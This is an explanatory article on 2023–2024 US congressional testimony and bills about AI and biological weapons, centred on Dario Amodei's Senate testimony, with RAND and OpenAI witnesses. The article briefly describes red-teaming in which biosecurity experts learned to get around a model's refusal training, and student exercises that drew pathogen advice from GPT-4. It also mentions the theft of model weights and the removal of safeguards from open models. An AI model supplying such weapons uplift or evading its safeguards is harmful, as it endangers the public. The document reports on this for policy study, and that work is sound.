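# AI and biological weapons in the US Congress, 2023 and 2024: testimony and legislative proposals

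## How Congress takes up a new danger, and where AI and biology stood in early 2023

In 2023 and 2024 the United States Congress considered whether artificial intelligence (AI) could help people make biological weapons, and what the federal government should do about it. Company heads and biosecurity experts told committees that AI systems might soon help people who could not make such weapons on their own. Members responded with bills. Some would have ordered federal agencies to study or plan for the risk, and others would have required checks on orders for synthetic DNA or on AI models. Senators also held closed meetings with outside experts, and four of them published a policy roadmap. As of July 2026 Congress had not enacted a law giving the government broad authority to regulate AI, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) by the Congressional Research Service,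 the nonpartisan research staff of Congress.

### The technology in plain terms

A large language model is an AI system that learns patterns from very large amounts of text, then answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best-known product of this kind. A biological design tool learns from biological data, such as protein or genetic sequences, and predicts or designs biological molecules. Researchers use these tools to work out the shapes of proteins and look for new drugs.

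A biological design tool produces information. Turning a genetic sequence into physical material takes gene synthesis, the manufacture of genetic material to order, which laboratories can buy from specialist companies. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, has a common protocol for gene synthesis screening, which means checking both the sequence in an order and the customer who placed it. Someone must then test the finished material, and the Congressional Research Service points out that a design from an AI system may not work.

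Uplift is the added ability to cause harm that a person gains from an AI system, compared with what the same person could do with other sources, such as the internet. A chatbot that correctly answers an alarming question gives no uplift if the person could have found the same answer in a few minutes with a search engine. It may give substantial uplift if the person would otherwise have misunderstood the material or given up.

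AI could help in two ways, by making existing knowledge easier to find and follow or by helping to design something that does not yet exist. The Future of Life Institute (2024), a group that campaigns for stronger controls on AI, linked the first to language models, which it said had given many more people access to hazardous information and reduced the skill in biology they would need. It linked the second to more specialized systems. The institute wrote that AI had already done both, a stronger claim than most of the warnings Congress heard, which concerned the near future.

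The difference affects who would be dangerous and which safeguards would help. Easier access to existing knowledge matters most for people with little training, because experts already have that knowledge. New designs are more of a concern with skilled people and well-equipped groups, because a design is of little use to anyone who cannot make and test it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, has warned that current screening tools could miss dangerous sequences newly designed by AI.

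### The path of a bill

Only a member of the House or Senate can introduce a bill. The bill then goes to a committee, and many bills get no further because committees receive far more than they can work on. The chair decides which ones get attention. The committee may hold a hearing on the bill. If the chair wants the bill to advance, the committee holds a markup, a meeting at which members propose amendments and vote on them. The markup ends when a majority votes to report the bill, which means sending it to the full chamber with the committee's approval. Committees rarely hold a markup unless they expect to win that vote, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025). A markup is therefore much better evidence of support than an introduction, which takes only one member.

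A reported bill goes on a calendar, a list of bills that the chamber may take up, and many stay there. In the House, majority party leaders largely control which bills reach the floor. They bring up most bills under a fast procedure called suspension of the rules, which limits debate to 40 minutes, bars floor amendments and requires a two-thirds vote. The Senate can move quickly if no senator objects. If one does, supporters usually need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, which can take several days of floor time, so a single determined senator can block a modest bill.

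Both chambers must then pass the same text. They can send amendments back and forth, or appoint a conference committee of members from each chamber to negotiate a compromise. The President has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill. Congress can override a veto with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, but it rarely succeeds.

A bill can become law only during the two-year Congress in which its sponsor introduced it. The 118th Congress began on January 3, 2023 and ended on January 3, 2025, the date on the final edition of the House Rules Committee's *Journal and History of Legislation* (2025). When a Congress ends, every unfinished bill dies, even if a committee has reported it or one chamber has passed it. A sponsor who wants to continue must reintroduce the proposal in the next Congress, under a new number, and start over.

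### Money and vehicles

Congress normally decides in one law that a program should exist and in another how much to spend on it. *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* (Saturno, 2023) explains that an authorization gives an agency the legal authority to do something, and often names a sum, while an appropriation allows the agency to spend. The sum in an authorization is a recommendation, and the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Key Terms* notes that it is not binding. A bill that authorized ten million dollars for a study of AI and biology would therefore not, by itself, provide any money.

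The separation between authorizing and funding a program comes from House and Senate rules, not the Constitution. Congress can therefore fund a program after its authorization has expired, though it still has the expired law to renew. Saturno notes that the appropriation in such cases in effect carries its own authorization.

Laws that come up for renewal are useful to members with small proposals. Floor time is scarce, and a bill that only asks a department for a risk assessment is unlikely to get several days of it. Its sponsors look for a legislative vehicle, a larger bill to which they can attach their text, often one that leaders expect to pass. The annual defense authorization bill is the usual example. Attaching text is easier in the Senate, where amendments generally do not have to concern the subject of the bill. House rules are stricter, but the House can waive them.

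In 2023, the natural place to attach proposals on health emergencies was the bill to renew the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act (PAHPA). Congress passed this law in 2006 to improve the country's readiness for health emergencies, whether deliberate, accidental or natural, and had renewed it twice, most recently in 2019. The law created the post of Assistant Secretary for Preparedness and Response (ASPR) in the Department of Health and Human Services. ASPR now also stands for the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response, which that official heads. The law was due to expire on September 30, 2023. In the week of July 17, committees in both chambers approved renewal bills, according to the National Association of Counties' *Senate HELP and House Energy and Commerce pass PAHPA reauthorizations* (2023). Congress did not enact a renewal before the law lapsed, which also held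 up the proposals attached to it.

### What a hearing is for

Committees hold hearings to gather information. The Congressional Research Service's *Types of Committee Hearings* (2026) sorts them into legislative, oversight, investigative and confirmation hearings. A committee can hold a legislative hearing before any bill exists, and it doesn't have to draft one afterwards. A hearing suggests that the chair thinks the subject deserves the committee's time, but it is much weaker evidence that the members agree on a remedy.

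Before a hearing, witnesses normally submit a written statement, which committees seldom limit in length. At the hearing they give an oral version, often only a few minutes long, and then senators ask questions, sometimes with a limit of five minutes each. The written statement may therefore include sentences the witness never said aloud, and an answer to a senator may go further than anything the witness had prepared. Senators can also send written questions after the hearing, and the committee may print the replies in the published record.

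Any senator may administer an oath to a witness, but most Senate committees rarely require one at legislative hearings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026). Oaths are more common at investigative and confirmation hearings. An oath formally commits a witness to tell the truth, but a sworn forecast is still an opinion. When a witness says under oath that something will probably happen in two or three years, listeners still have to ask what evidence supports the forecast.

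### Which committees had a claim

Each chamber's rules assign subjects to its committees in broad lists, and many of the entries are older than the technology. The *Standing Rules of the Senate* mention neither artificial intelligence nor biological weapons in the lists for the four committees that took an interest. The subjects for Energy and Commerce, the main health committee in the House, appear in *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives*.

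| Committee | Subjects that gave it a claim |
|---|---|
| Senate Judiciary | Civil and criminal court proceedings; patents; protection of trade against monopolies |
| Senate Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (HELP) | Public health; biomedical research |
| Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs | Organization of the executive branch; homeland security |
| Senate Commerce, Science, and Transportation | Science and technology policy; standards and measurement; interstate commerce |
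| House Energy and Commerce | Public health and quarantine; biomedical research; interstate commerce |
| House Science, Space, and Technology | Scientific research; technical standards, including the work of NIST |
| House Homeland Security | Functions of the Department of Homeland Security, including related cybersecurity |

When a bill falls under the jurisdiction of several committees, the Senate almost always refers it only to the one whose subject predominates in the text. A senator who writes a proposal as a change to public health law can thus expect it to go to HELP, while a similar proposal about technical standards would more likely go to Commerce. The House refers a bill to every committee with jurisdiction over some part of it and names one of them as primary. Jurisdiction restricts hearings less than it restricts referrals, so a committee can question witnesses about a danger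 and never receive a bill on it.

### The moment: November 2022 to July 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and it had 100 million monthly users within about two months. Members of Congress could now try a technology that most of them had known only from briefings, if at all. On March 14, 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable model that accepted images as well as text. Anthropic, a rival company, introduced its assistant, Claude, the same day.

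Few federal measures applied specifically to these systems. NIST published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks early in 2023. In May, President Biden and Vice President Harris called in the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to discuss the safety of their products.

On July 21 the administration announced promises from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) listed biosecurity among the most significant risks that testing before release should guard against. The detailed text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight commitments. In the first, the companies promised red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system behave harmfully in order to test it. They would use both their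 own staff and outsiders, and would give significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks. These include uplift, though the text doesn't use that word and refers instead to whether a system could "lower barriers to entry for weapons development, design, acquisition, or use".

Other commitments addressed the same danger less directly. The companies would share information with one another and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. They would protect the weights of unreleased models. Weights are the learned numbers that make a model work, and anyone who obtains them can run a copy. The companies would also publish reports on significant new models, including safety test results when it was responsible to disclose them.

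However, where the text refers to particular models, it covers only generative models more powerful overall than any then on the market. It lists GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the systems a model would have to exceed. The promises about testing new models therefore did not apply to the chatbots people were already using. They probably did not cover specialized biological design tools either, because such a tool, however capable in its own field, would not be more powerful overall than GPT-4.

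The commitments also did not explain how red teaming should affect the decision to release a model, according to GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, an analysis from a research organization that studies AI policy. A company could find a serious biological risk, report it and release the model anyway without clearly breaking its word. The administration described the commitments as only a first step towards binding obligations and said that new laws would be necessary. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Eight more companies joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

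### Dates, March 2023 to January 2025

- **March 14, 2023:** OpenAI releases GPT-4.
- **May 2023:** The President and Vice President meet the heads of four AI companies.
- **Week of July 17, 2023:** Senate HELP and House Energy and Commerce approve bills to renew PAHPA.
- **July 21, 2023:** Seven companies make voluntary commitments at the White House.
- **July 25, 2023:** Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, testifies before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee.
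- **September 12, 2023:** Eight more companies join the voluntary commitments.
- **September 13, 2023:** Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer convenes the first of nine closed AI Insight Forums.
- **September 30, 2023:** PAHPA lapses.
- **October 30, 2023:** President Biden signs an executive order on AI.
- **May 15, 2024:** Four senators publish the Senate AI roadmap.
- **January 3, 2025:** The 118th Congress ends.

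## The claim that AI would soon help people make biological weapons: Dario Amodei's testimony of July 25, 2023

Four days after the White House announced the voluntary commitments made by Anthropic and six other companies, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned a Senate subcommittee that AI could help many more people carry out large biological attacks within two to three years. He based this warning on a study that Anthropic had carried out with biosecurity experts and on how quickly AI systems were improving.

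The Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law held the hearing on July 25, 2023. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. Amodei testified alongside two computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Bengio had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, for work on the methods behind modern AI. Russell studied how people could keep control of systems more capable than themselves. Blumenthal put all three under oath, as is the committee's custom. The official transcript is the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024).

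Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, divided the risks of AI by how soon they would arrive. Bias, privacy and misinformation were already problems, and loss of control over highly autonomous systems was further off. He asked senators to concentrate on the period in between, when he expected AI to become much better at science and engineering. He worried about cyberattacks and about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but he described a study only in biology. He noted that Jason Matheny, head of the research organization RAND, had raised similar concerns with the Senate that March.

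Amodei argued that some steps in making a biological weapon took specialist knowledge that was not on Google or in textbooks. Few people had that knowledge, which helped prevent attacks. He said AI systems could already supply some of the missing steps, though "incompletely and unreliably". If they continued to improve as they had, he saw a substantial risk that in two to three years they would supply all of them, and many more people could then carry out attacks.

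### Knowledge that is hard to find

In an August 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Amodei said that many of the alarming things people got chatbots to say about biology were easy to look up and did not worry him. He thought such examples made the real danger harder to see. He was concerned about knowledge that is scattered across many textbooks or that nobody has written down, such as how to tell what went wrong when a laboratory procedure fails. A language model learns mostly from public text, but one trained on all the textbooks might be able to put the scattered pieces together.

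Unwritten knowledge is a harder case. Much of what an experienced laboratory worker knows comes from practice, and a beginner cannot acquire steady technique by reading. But part of that experience is diagnosing failures, which people can do in words. A beginner can describe a failed attempt to a chatbot and ask for the likely cause, which isn't possible with a textbook. How far such advice can replace practice depends on what people manage to do in a laboratory, and Anthropic's published account describes experts questioning a model but reports no laboratory work.

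In his spoken opening statement, but not in the written text, Amodei called the scarcity of expertise "one of the things that currently keeps us safe from attacks". An attacker also needs materials, equipment, money and time to work undetected, and very few people want to cause mass death. If these other barriers are what usually stop an attack, a better source of knowledge would change little. But some groups may already have everything except the expertise, and a capable model would help them most. The rarity of past attacks is a poor guide to how many such groups exist, because people who know they lack the skill may never try.

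### What Anthropic had tested

The evidence about existing models came from red teaming. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) described this work publicly the day after the hearing. Over six months, the company spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts, who tried to get harmful biological information out of its model.

The team began by deciding which information would be dangerous, how someone would have to combine it to do harm, and how accurate it would need to be. The experts then worked with the model through a special interface that lacked the monitoring and enforcement tools on Anthropic's public product. They learned how to get around the model's training to refuse. The company also developed numerical tests of the model's abilities but did not publish the scores.

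Anthropic reported that the most advanced models could sometimes produce accurate, detailed and useful knowledge at an expert's level, infrequently in most of the areas it studied and more often in others. Larger models did better, and the company expected access to outside tools to make models more capable still. It concluded that a model without safeguards could help a malicious person work faster than they could with the internet alone, and could let them do things they otherwise could not. It judged both effects "likely small today, but growing relatively fast".

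That is a claim of uplift, which Anthropic had not yet measured. The company called a comparison with a search engine a very important experiment to run in future. Until then, its estimate of how much a model added was a judgment by people who had seen the model's answers. A later Anthropic study included people without a model and found some uplift to novices, but even the best plan from a participant with a model contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

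The use of expert testers also limits what the exercise could show about how much a model would help a novice. An expert can recognize a correct answer, discard a wrong one and ask a better question next time. A novice may be unable to do any of these things, so a model that gives an expert impressive answers could still mislead a novice. Amodei said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the models usually failed at the key missing pieces and sometimes made things up even when they seemed to succeed, which he described as "the thing that's keeping us safe". Expert testing is still a sensible way to find out the most a model can do, which may be more useful to a company trying to anticipate a danger than knowing what an average user would get out of the current version.

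Unreliable answers matter a great deal when a task has many steps. Suppose, for illustration, that a task has ten steps and one uncorrected error ruins it. If a model is right half the time on each step, and its errors are independent, it will succeed about once in a thousand attempts. If it is right 90 percent of the time on each step, it will succeed in about 35 percent of attempts, and at 99 percent, in about 90 percent of attempts. Amodei could therefore say without contradiction that the models of 2023 were too unreliable to be of much use to an attacker and that a moderate improvement might make them dangerous. Checking how close they were would require the success rates, which Anthropic did not release.

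Amodei told the senators that he would describe the findings only "at a very coarse level of detail", and offered a private briefing to any senator who wanted one. He said that the government officials and private researchers the company had already briefed, whom he did not name, all found the results disquieting. There is a good reason for secrecy, since a full list of what a model got right could help an attacker. But Anthropic could probably have published more about its method without that danger, such as the number of experts, the number of tasks and the overall scores. Without them, outsiders had to rely on the company's own reading of its results. Anthropic did say it wanted impartial third parties to take on such tests.

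### Extrapolating two to three years

Amodei wrote that the power of an AI system depends roughly on the product of the number of chips used to train it, their speed, and the effectiveness of the training algorithms. He said that the number of chips was growing by a factor of two to five each year, that chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and that algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. He gave no source for these figures.

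Doubling every two years means growing about 1.4 times a year. One year's growth is then 2 × 1.4 × 2, or about 5.7 times, at the low end of his ranges and 5 × 2 × 2, or 20 times, at the high end. If those rates continued, the total would grow 32 to 400 times in two years and about 180 to 8,000 times in three. That range is very wide for a forecast with a window of only one year, between two and three years away.

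A larger difficulty is that the forecast concerned what a model would be able to do, while the product of the three numbers measures what goes into training it. Even if the inputs grew exactly as Amodei described, nobody could work out from them alone when a model would be able to guide someone through every difficult step in making a weapon. That would also require evidence of how performance on those steps improved as models grew.

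Anthropic did have some evidence of this kind. Its testers had found that larger models were more capable, and Amodei said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that comparing the newest models with earlier ones showed "every sign" of a real problem in two or three years. This trend supports the forecast much better than the growth in chips does, but Anthropic did not publish it, so outsiders could not see how many models the company had compared or how steadily they had improved.

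Amodei's experience also supported his prediction. At OpenAI in 2018, he had helped to document the smooth improvement of AI systems, and he had seen it continue since. In the interview, he compared biology with other skills that models had acquired as they grew, such as the ability of OpenAI's GPT-3 to do arithmetic. But some of these skills had appeared rather suddenly, which makes it hard to predict when a new one will appear. A model that gets a task right one time in a hundred may soon get it right one time in ten, or may not improve for several years.

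Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, was more doubtful. He thought more data and computing power alone were unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people in every relevant ability. He expected this to take several new ideas, including better ways for systems to plan over long periods. He also mentioned reports that developers were running out of high-quality text to train on.

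A system could be dangerous in biology well before it matched people at everything, so Russell's doubts do not refute Amodei's forecast. In the interview, Amodei argued that factual knowledge counted for a lot in biology and that models already had a great deal of it. Russell himself did not advise waiting. He recalled that in 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms, and that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day.

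The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, brought up OpenAI's decision, made while Amodei worked there, not to release an earlier language model, GPT-2, because of possible misuse. By 2023 that fear looked laughable. Amodei answered that OpenAI had presented the decision as an experiment in being careful and had admitted that it might be unnecessary. He added that researchers now had far more evidence about how models improve. This is a reasonable defense of caution in both cases, though it also implies that developers had been unsure how to tell a dangerous model from a harmless one.

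### From better models to more attackers

After its tests, Anthropic changed how it trained its models so that they could better distinguish harmful from harmless uses of biology, and added filters to catch the detailed, connected answers that an attacker would need. The company said that the training changes meaningfully reduced harmful answers. But Amodei acknowledged on the Dwarkesh Podcast that this kind of training leaves the underlying knowledge in place and only teaches the model not to reveal it.

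He was more worried about models that responsible companies did not control. Malicious groups could build their own, steal one from a company's servers, or adapt a powerful enough open-weight model if someone released one. When asked in the same interview whether Anthropic could stop a government that made stealing its model a top priority, he said, "They would succeed."

In all of these cases, someone with perfect instructions would still have to obtain materials and use them, which a text-based system cannot do for them. The other two witnesses noted that AI systems were starting to take actions as well as produce text. Russell wrote that they could already buy goods and services online, including laboratory services, and hire people to do physical tasks. Bengio imagined a future system that would do this without human direction, using workers who might not know what they were contributing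 to. Both described ways AI could get around these physical barriers, but neither offered evidence that anyone had used it to do so.

### How the forecast changed with the telling

Amodei gave several versions of the forecast within about two weeks, and they differ in ways that matter for judging whether he was right.

| Occasion | What he or Anthropic expected | Stated condition |
|---|---|---|
| Written statement | "Substantial risk" in two to three years that AI fills in every missing piece | Guardrails and mitigations are not in place |
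| Opening statement at the hearing | The same risk over the same period | None |
| Answer to Blumenthal | Biological risks "likely to come in 2 to 3 years" | None |
| Answer to Hawley | 2025 or 2026, "maybe even some chance of 2024" | Nothing restrains what people can do with AI systems |
| Anthropic's published account | Risks that may become real in two to three years | The risks go unmitigated |
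| Podcast interview in August | "It could be 50-50" | None |

The written forecast described a world without good safeguards, so it could still be correct if companies installed them and no one then got dangerous help from a chatbot. The spoken version left out this condition and sounded like a prediction of what would happen regardless. Amodei went straight on to describe Anthropic's safeguards and ask for government action, so an attentive listener could have inferred the condition, but someone who heard only the forecast would not have known about it.

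He also changed the ending when he spoke. He had written that AI could widen the range of people with the "technical capability" to conduct a large attack, but at the hearing he spoke of AI "enabling many more actors to carry out large-scale biological attacks". The spoken wording makes it less clear that a technically capable person would still need materials, equipment and practice.

Amodei gave the dates near the end of the hearing, when Hawley asked each witness for one or two things that Congress should do at once. He recommended testing and said it had to start quickly. He said that, to focus people's minds on the biological risks, he would "really target" 2025 and 2026, and possibly 2024. He seems to have meant this partly as a deadline for the government. Either way, 2024 was earlier than the written statement's estimate of two to three years, which from July 2023 would be the middle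 of 2025 to the middle of 2026.

In all of these versions, Amodei was forecasting what AI systems would be capable of, not predicting an actual attack. His "50-50" remark suggests that he thought the forecast could well be wrong. When it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic said that it could no longer confidently rule out uplift to people with a basic scientific background. In January 2026, Amodei wrote that people were "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023 (SiliconANGLE, 2026), though he was referring to AI in general.

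Reuters led its report on the hearing with the possibility of a biological attack. It quoted Amodei as saying that AI tools could fill in some of the steps, but omitted the rest of his sentence, in which he said they did so incompletely and unreliably. It did report his view that AI could not yet help build a biological weapon. A press release issued the next day by Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders About Principles for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, omitted Amodei's forecast. It covered elections, rogue AI, foreign competitors, incident reporting and open-weight models, and mentioned a pandemic virus only as something an AI system might create on its own.

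### What Amodei asked Congress to do

Amodei made three recommendations, none specific to biology. He wanted the United States to secure the supply chain for AI, from the machines that make chips to the trained models on companies' servers. Tighter control of chips would make it harder for hostile groups to train a powerful model of their own, and mandatory security standards would make it harder to steal one. Replying to Hawley about the country's dependence on chips from Taiwan, he guessed that moving production to the United States would take five to seven years, well beyond the date he had given for the biological risks.

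His main proposal was a system of mandatory testing and auditing. Developers would test powerful new models at regular points during training and again before release, and they could not sell a model that failed. This would go well beyond the voluntary commitments, under which companies had promised to test their models but not to withhold any that failed. Tests for national security dangers, including the misuse of biology, would come first, and the government could later add tests for problems such as bias or threats to privacy. In his opening statement he said outside testers and the government's own security experts should take part. He did not mind whether a new agency or an existing one ran the system.

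Amodei also asked Congress to fund better safety tests. He wrote that it was hard to discover everything a model could do without first releasing it widely, and that regulators' approval would mean little if they could not measure a danger. He proposed that NIST oversee the work, and supported a planned national computing resource for AI researchers that could pay for some of it. A law requiring companies to pass safety tests in 2023 would have depended on methods that Amodei described as being in their infancy. At the hearing, he predicted that at least one model would pass its tests and then turn out to be unsafe.

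Blumenthal asked whether the law should also set qualifications for the testers. He noted that Anthropic had worked with biosecurity experts, whereas he understood that another company, which he did not name, had used graduate students. Amodei declined to criticize other companies. He agreed that testers needed a very high level of expertise, and said the key to the biology work had been bringing in leading experts and concentrating on a few things. But he thought it mattered more for the rules to change as people learned which tests worked, and compared AI to the early years of aviation, when no one knew what made an aircraft crash.

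A fixed rule could have required the wrong testers, because the right ones depend on the question. Graduate students might be suitable for part of testing whether a model helps non-experts.

Amodei acknowledged in his written statement that the standards he proposed could cause a "substantial slowdown in AI development", and that this might be necessary. He hoped the standards would instead push companies to compete on safety. He did not repeat the warning about a slowdown when he spoke at the hearing.

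### A witness with a stake

Amodei had a commercial interest in the rules he was recommending. He had left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela and other former OpenAI employees, according to Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023). By September 2023 the company had raised billions of dollars from Google, Salesforce and Amazon. At the hearing, Hawley asked how much of Anthropic Google owned. Amodei could not remember exactly, but agreed that press reports of a $300 million investment for at least 10 percent sounded broadly correct. He said Google controlled no board seats.

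Compulsory testing would cost every developer money, but a well-funded company that already did such tests could comply more easily than a small one. Limits on open-weight models would hurt competitors that gave their models away. That November, Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that people had repeatedly cited the biological danger as a reason for caution about open releases. A company that warns that AI will soon be powerful enough to help make weapons is also telling investors that the technology will be powerful.

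However, Amodei was describing a danger in his own company's product and proposing rules that could have delayed its next one. He said he kept building systems he considered so dangerous because he expected great benefits from AI, feared that the country's adversaries would take over if American developers stopped, and believed that researchers needed powerful models to make them safe. These arguments support his company's strategy as well as the public good, and readers cannot separate the two motives from the testimony alone. His commercial interest is a strong reason to want evidence from someone who does not sell AI systems, particularly since his company has kept the details private, though it does not make his forecast wrong.

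### What Bengio and Russell added

Bengio and Russell, neither of whom ran an AI company, shared Amodei's concern about biology. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) argued that AI makes dangerous work easier by giving powerful tools to people who are not experts. He included biological design tools as well as chatbots, since a system that helps design medicines could also help design a weapon. He thought the systems available at the time could be deliberately misused, whereas Amodei saw only early signs of danger.

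Part of the evidence for this was thin. Bengio and Russell both drew on an exercise in which students without expertise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology questioned chatbots for an hour and got advice about dangerous pathogens from GPT-4. The organizers concluded that the companies' safety training was inadequate, and the answers do seem to have been alarming. But the exercise tested only what chatbots would tell the students, so it could not show whether they could have used the information.

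Bengio wanted licenses for companies and people with access to highly capable systems, and automatic screening of users' requests. He also proposed monitoring and restricting how biotechnology and drug companies share sensitive data and create new or modified organisms. This would apply even when the AI system involved was small.

Russell focused on what should happen after a company released a dangerous system. If it helped terrorists build biological weapons, he said, the government should force the company to withdraw it until the company could show that this would never happen again. Because a long withdrawal could put a company out of business, developers would have a strong reason to understand their systems before selling them. Amodei supported recalls as a backup in case the tests missed something. Blumenthal, a former state attorney general, remarked that consumers often ignore recalls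 and that AI recalls would need real enforcement. All three witnesses agreed that companies should have to report serious failures, which no law then required.

A company can switch off a chatbot that runs on its own computers. Amodei explained that it can also watch for misuse, block a user or change what the model will answer. It can do none of these things once it has published the model's weights, because other people have copies. Bengio, who had supported open-source software throughout his career, told the subcommittee that the most immediate remedy was to stop releasing large trained models. He said training one from scratch cost about a hundred million dollars, but adapting a released one to a new purpose was very cheap.

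Amodei took a narrower position. He said open release was good for most of science, that small and medium-sized models did not seem seriously dangerous, and that even the largest open-weight models so far carried relatively limited risks. He objected to where the trend was leading, and wanted supporters of open release to show how they would keep people from removing a model's safeguards. Russell proposed making developers liable. He said that if a company sold enriched uranium in supermarkets with a label advising customers not to put too much in one place, nobody would accept the label as a defense when a customer built a bomb.

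## What other witnesses told Congress about AI and biological weapons

Other witnesses warned Congress about AI and biological weapons in 2023, some of them before Dario Amodei did. They included the head of OpenAI, two people from RAND and the director of a university center for health security. Most thought the danger was serious, but they worried about different dangers and relied more on expert judgment than on measurement. At a Senate hearing in September, two witnesses disagreed about whether a lack of information was what had kept people from making these weapons.

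### RAND and OpenAI, February to May 2023

Jason Matheny, RAND's president, had previously led White House policy on technology and national security. On February 28 he described synthetic biology and AI to the House Intelligence Committee as separate threats (*RAND President and CEO Presenting to House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence*, 2023). He said that new tools in synthetic biology, the engineering of organisms and genetic material, could enable a state, a group or a single person to construct viruses capable of killing many millions of people. He linked AI to cyber weapons and disinformation.

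Eight days later, on March 8, Matheny told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs in a written statement, *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (2023), that the dangers of AI included the design of advanced biological weapons. He thought AI might help design pathogens "much more destructive than those found in nature", but he did not say when and gave no evidence that it could already do so.

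Amodei later cited Matheny's testimony as similar to his own, but Amodei feared wider access to existing expertise, while Matheny was concerned about weapons that did not yet exist.

Seven of Matheny's eight proposals concerned AI in general. One was that the government consider tracking where powerful computing hardware went and what people used it for. Only the eighth, more investment in biosecurity and biodefense, dealt with biology. Better defenses would help against an outbreak from any cause, so Congress could have accepted this proposal without first deciding how much AI added to the danger.

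On April 19, Matheny told a Senate Armed Services subcommittee that using large AI models to develop "very capable biological weapons" posed grave risks, according to FCW's *AI/ML advancements outpacing federal policies, cyber experts warn* (2023). RAND's overview of the testimony, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), reports that he thought the most likely danger came from models stolen from the United States or built with American technology.

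Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified on May 16 before the Senate Judiciary subcommittee that would hear Amodei in July. Altman supported licenses for the most powerful future models, and Senator Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked him how a law should define them. Altman replied that the easiest way would be to set a threshold for the computing power used in training. But he preferred a list of dangerous abilities, so that any model with one of them would need a license.

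Ossoff pressed Altman for examples. Altman wanted to send a more considered answer later, but said that a model that "could help create novel biological agents would be a great threshold", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record. His other example was a model that could manipulate people's behavior or beliefs. After the hearing, Fox News asked him for an example of "scary AI", and he began with a system that could design new pathogens (*OpenAI CEO Sam Altman speaks after congressional hearing on AI*).

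Altman's preferred threshold is closer to the danger than a limit on computing power is, since it could cover a small biological design tool that took little computing power to train. But it would be harder to enforce, because a company knows roughly how much computing power it will use before training starts but can discover a model's abilities only by testing it afterward. The word "help" is also vague, since a good textbook helps too. A regulator would have to decide how much help should trigger the rule and how to measure it.

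### Is information the barrier?

On September 19, 2023, a subcommittee of the Senate Homeland Security committee questioned three witnesses under oath about threats from new technologies. One was Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND who had worked on technology and national security at the White House. In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, Alstott (2023) wrote that AI models could already help nonstate groups with biological attacks that would cause pandemics, from conception to execution. He expected that, without safeguards, better models would keep lowering the barriers until one person acting alone could kill millions.

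His three-page statement included no evidence for the claim about existing models. Maggie Hassan, the New Hampshire Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, asked whether terrorists could use AI to develop modified biological or chemical weapons. She said a researcher had told a closed Senate forum the week before that his team had got instructions for a biological weapon from Meta's AI system. Alstott said that there was a risk and that RAND was still working out how large it was. Its researchers were comparing how quickly teams with and without AI could design a biological weapon, but the experiment was unfinished and he could not discuss interim results (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Advanced Technology*, 2023).

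Both statements can be true, because a model can assist an attacker without adding much to what the attacker could do without it. But a senator who read only the written version could easily have concluded that RAND had already measured a serious effect.

Alstott also argued that information mattered more in biology than in other fields. Someone who knows how to build a nuclear bomb still has to obtain nuclear material, which is very difficult. A contagious disease multiplies in the people it infects, so he thought the physical obstacles were much lower and called information barriers "the last barriers" to biological weapons. He said that nonstate groups had tried to use such weapons on a large scale but had never succeeded. He added that classified records contained some fairly recent near misses, which the public cannot check. He did not say that AI had played a part in any of them.

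Dewey Murdick, who directed Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, spoke next and disagreed. He said that chatbots making it easier to learn how to create dangerous pathogens might matter less than people expected, because "the information barrier is already extremely low". He thought other measures, such as screening DNA sequences and taking better care of the country's large collections of genomic data, probably deserved higher priority. He did not dismiss the danger from AI, and wanted the government to keep monitoring any threat it decided not to act on immediately.

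If Murdick was right, a chatbot would add little, and biological attacks must be rare for some reason other than ignorance. Alstott's view implied that AI was weakening the main protection that remained. They may have disagreed partly because "information" can mean either published facts or the unwritten know-how that Amodei had described. Neither man separated the two in his opening remarks.

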